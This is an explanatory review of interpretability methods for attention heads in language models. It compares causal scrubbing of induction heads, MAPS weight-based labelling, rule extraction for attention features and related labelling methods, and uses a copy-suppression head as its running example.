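CSPA is a custom-made test for one head. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at that nonprofit AI safety laboratory, offers a general recipe. It treats a hypothesis about a model as a claim about which activations can change places without affecting the model's behaviour. The test works as follows:

1. State which features of the input each component's output depends on.
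2. For each component, pick another input at random from those that agree on these features.
3. Replace the component's activation with the one it had on the other input.
4. Measure how much the model's loss rises.

The description of L10H7 implies that the head's output depends only on which tokens the earlier layers predict and whether those tokens have already appeared. A researcher could test this by replacing the head's output on "All's fair in love and" with its output on a different text where " love" has also appeared and has about the same probability. If the description is complete, the model's prediction should barely change. Unlike CSPA, this swap would test how strongly the head attends, because the replacement output is computed with the attention from the other text. Good matches would be hard to find, since the head may suppress several tokens at once.

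The companion study, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested the best-known label, "induction head", on OpenWebText. It used a model with two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward blocks. The researchers picked three heads by eye. L1H5 and L1H6, in the second layer, looked like induction heads on the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", and L0H0 looked like a head that attends to the previous token.

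They did not score every position. They selected current tokens after which a simple induction rule predicts the next token better than word-pair frequencies do, and kept only the positions with those tokens. On these positions, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. Giving the two induction heads an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The score is the share of this difference that a hypothesis recovers:

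loss recovered = (0.213 − L_scrubbed) / (0.213 − 0.160)

In the standard account of induction, the head's query input comes only from the current token, its key input only from the previous-token head, and its value input only from the attended token. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
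| First-layer heads also matter, but only through their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads stay intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those four act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The previous-token head also has exceptions, such as after "a" or a quotation mark | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

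The usual explanation of an "induction head" recovers about a third of what these heads contribute, even on text chosen to favour it, and less when every token is scored. The two heads can still be called induction heads, but the label gives only a rough idea of where they attend and what they copy, and it leaves out much of the information they use. The researchers asked some of the people who wrote the original study of induction heads to guess the result, and their guesses were roughly right. Specialists apparently already took the label loosely, but someone who first sees it in a later paper may take it more literally.

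The query was the weakest part of the standard account, as it was for L10H7. In both cases, researchers largely understood what the head writes but oversimplified what makes it attend.

In all six rows of the table, the combined score is within 1.5 points of the product of the three separate scores. The two parts of CSPA follow the same pattern for L10H7, since 95.2% times 81.1% is 77.2%, close to the measured 76.9%. McDougall and colleagues never combined their fitted attention rule, which scored 61%, with the OV part of CSPA. If those two scores also multiply, the combination would explain about 49% of the head's effect; if the losses add instead, it would explain about 42%. These are rough estimates, but either is probably a better guide than 76.9% to how well the written description could replace the head.

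Researchers who use causal scrubbing must decide how specific to make the hypothesis. A hypothesis that permits no swaps scores 100%, because it leaves the model intact. The version that kept four first-layer heads intact had the highest score in the table, but the researchers were unhappy with it because it included fewer claims about those heads. They preferred to look for a more specific hypothesis even if it scored slightly lower, though they had no formula for how much lower a score to accept.

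The score also depends heavily on the baseline. In another experiment, on a small model that checks whether brackets balance, a hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss but left the model with a loss of 1.22. A model that gave every input the same probability, based on how often brackets balance in the data, would have a loss of 0.57. The percentage was high because the original model was very confident, so the baseline, which used wrong activations, had an enormous loss.

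The method saves researchers from designing an ablation for each hypothesis. Redwood Research recommends using it "in the inner loop", with the score guiding each revision, but this makes it easier to overfit a hypothesis to the test text. The induction study used validation data, which guards against the model having memorised the text but not against researchers adjusting their hypotheses to fit that sample. The method is also laborious, because someone has to rewrite the model's computation so that each path can take a different input. The researchers left out formal statements of their hypotheses because they found them cumbersome.

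### MAPS: reading a head's function from its weights

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces MAPS, a method that finds a head's function without running the model, and so takes much less compute. For each head, MAPS computes the same kind of vocabulary table that McDougall and colleagues used for L10H7's OV circuit.

In its first form, MAPS checks the table against a list of known relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. For each pair, such as France and Paris, it checks whether "Paris" is among the tokens the head raises most when it attends to "France". The head's score is the share of pairs that pass. To look for suppression, MAPS reverses the sign of the table. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, which is a low bar. For copying, the test of each pair is stricter in most models,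 because the attended token itself must rank first among the tokens the head raises.

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1 70B, and checked the results in several ways.

- **Random weights.** They replaced the heads with random matrices of similar size. In five models, none of the matrices passed the threshold for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.
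- **Outputs on text.** They ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and compared each head's output with the prediction from its weights. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was above 0.7 for most relations, but only 0.44 for matching a job to a workplace.
- **Ablation.** In Pythia 12B, removing the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%, and accuracy on control tasks barely changed.
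- **New inputs.** For names that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, the correlations were as high as for single tokens, or nearly so, in 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation. In the rest they were still at least 0.63.

The ablation is good evidence about a group of heads but weaker evidence for any single label, because a run could remove up to 150 heads in the smaller models.

MAPS uses only a head's weights to describe what it would write if it attended to a token. It doesn't analyse the QK circuit, so it can't predict whether the head will attend. In Pythia 12B, the correlation between its descriptions and the heads' outputs was 0.89 for copying when each head could attend only to the word in question, but fell to 0.60 when the heads could also attend to the rest of the prompt. For copying names, it fell from 0.86 to 0.57.

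MAPS also found the name movers and negative name movers from the IOI study, along with 25 other heads in GPT-2 Small that copy or suppress names. Every previously labelled head it recovered also had other functions. This supports being suspicious of narrow labels in general, although some of those functions may be weak, given the threshold of 15%.

The results depend on the list of relations. In GPT-2 XL, 23 heads passed the test for suppressing names, but only 8 passed the one for common words. At least 15 heads therefore passed for names but not for common words, so they get the narrower label. Some of them may really be specific to names, as L10H7 once seemed to be. A researcher whose list contained only names could not have told these heads from general suppressors.

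The second form of MAPS needs no list. It finds the 30 tokens whose vectors a head's weights amplify most relative to their original length, and takes the five tokens the head promotes most for each. It then prompts GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to describe any pattern or report that there is none. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and for a much larger share of heads in the middle and upper layers than in the early ones. It described one head as extending periods of time, from "day" to "month" and from "month" to "year".

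Validation of these descriptions was fairly light. Human judges found that GPT-4o was right about the presence or absence of a pattern in 80% of cases. This check tested whether a description fits 150 entries from a table of about 2.5 billion, but not whether it predicts anything about new text. The choice of entries also matters a great deal. When Elhelo and Geva instead selected the entries with the highest raw scores, the two selections overlapped by an average of only 1% in GPT-2 XL.

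The automatic pipeline would also misdescribe L10H7, which mainly suppresses tokens. The pipeline gives GPT-4o only the tokens a head promotes, so the description would miss the ones L10H7 suppresses. Elhelo and Geva mention that they could extend the pipeline to suppression.

### Rules for when a feature is active

MAPS has no rule for when a head acts. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such rules automatically. They worked with the features that make up a head's output and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for every head in GPT-2 Small.

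The basic rule, which Friedman and colleagues call a skip-gram rule, is that a feature becomes active if the current token has one property and some earlier token has another. For example, one feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier. They derived the rules by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the destination and one at the source, and keeping the pairs that matter most.

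Friedman and colleagues also looked for exceptions, which they call absence rules. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, but less so if "twitter" appears in the text, because that word draws attention away from the rest of the address. A person who reads only the passages where a feature is most active would never notice such an exception, since it doesn't apply there. To check that the exceptions are causal, the researchers put the distracting word at the front of suitable passages one to four times, and the activation fell further with each copy.

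Most of the features had a good description with about 100 skip-gram rules each. Features in later layers needed more rules, and their descriptions were still worse. The share of exceptions is less clear, because the paper reports it as over a quarter of features in its abstract, over a third in its introduction and a majority in its results.

The rules are easy to score. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 passages with the highest activation and 100 random passages with no activation. They selected the rules on half of these passages and tested them on the other half, so this method does supply held-out text. However, the sample leaves out every passage where the feature is weakly active, and active passages are far more common in it than in real documents.

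How often a feature is active in a sample can greatly affect what fraction of detections are correct. Suppose a set of rules detects 90% of the positions where the feature is active and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a sample with equal numbers of both, 95% of the detections are correct. If the feature is active at one position in a thousand, the same rules are right in fewer than 2% of their detections.

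This format would not suit L10H7 well. Each rule names particular features, but copy suppression applies to whichever token the model predicts. The description would need one rule for " love", another for " Adobe", and so on for the more than 46,000 tokens that McDougall and colleagues count as suppressed. A single sentence with a variable for the predicted token is shorter and covers tokens that nobody has tested. Beyond the first layer, the rules also refer to features instead of words, and those features need their own descriptions.

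### Labels from a single score

Other recent methods label heads by running the same test on every head in a model. *Head Pursuit* (2025) starts from a property such as colours or numbers and scores each head by how well its output matches directions from a fixed dictionary. This can quickly find a small group of heads that affect how a model writes about colours. L10H7 would probably score low on every property, since the tokens it suppresses change with the text and share no topic.

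The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes a pipeline that finds a neuron that predicts a certain token, collects prompts that strongly activate it, identifies the heads responsible for that activation, and generates explanations of those heads. These explanations cover only the collected prompts, so they have the same weakness as a label from a narrow task.

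It is an open question how well these labels hold up on new tasks, but *Gaze Heads* (2026) provides one good example of a check. The researchers showed six-panel comic strips to a model that handles both images and text, and asked it about each panel in turn. They scored all 1,152 heads by whether their attention moved to the panel in question, and called the highest-scoring ones gaze heads. A program can calculate this score without a person judging individual heads.

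*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) then compared the published list with heads that matter in a different task. It grouped those heads by the step they perform and counted how many were among the top 100 gaze heads.

| Step in the new task | Heads | In the published top 100 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the next panel | 32 | 23 | 2.8 |
| Binding, query and key | 18 | 3 | 1.6 |
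| Relay | 16 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Choice of language | 16 | 0 | 1.4 |

The label "gaze heads" transferred well, but only to one step of the process. Someone who took it to mean the heads that control what the model describes would have missed most of the heads involved in binding, relaying and language selection.

### Combining the methods

None of these methods supplies everything on the list. The next table shows what each provides when a researcher uses it as published.

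| Requirement | CSPA | Causal scrubbing of induction | MAPS | Feature rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and weighting | OpenWebText, weighted by effect | OpenWebText, selected tokens | None; counts token pairs | OpenWebText, extreme activations only |
| When the head acts | Partly | Which inputs matter | No | Yes, for each feature |
| How strongly it attends | No | Tests claims about its inputs, but gives no formula | No | No |
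| What it writes | Direction | Which inputs matter | Promoted or suppressed tokens | An output feature, without a description |
| Baselines | Mean ablation and other heads | Unrelated text | Random weights, random heads and control tasks | None from random rules |
| Held-out text | No | No | New multi-token names | Yes |
| Main cost | Designing an ablation for one head | Rewriting the model's computation | Little computing, but lists of relations | Autoencoders for every head |

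The largest gap is the rule for how strongly a head attends. For L10H7, Friedman and colleagues' way of splitting attention scores may help fill it. McDougall and colleagues did not use sparse autoencoders to study the unexplained part of the head's query. A researcher could now split the query into features and list the ones that contribute most to the attention on " love", " Adobe" and "John". If the same few features recur across many tokens, they could become terms in the attention rule. If the features differ for every token, the rule may never be much shorter than a table of the whole vocabulary.
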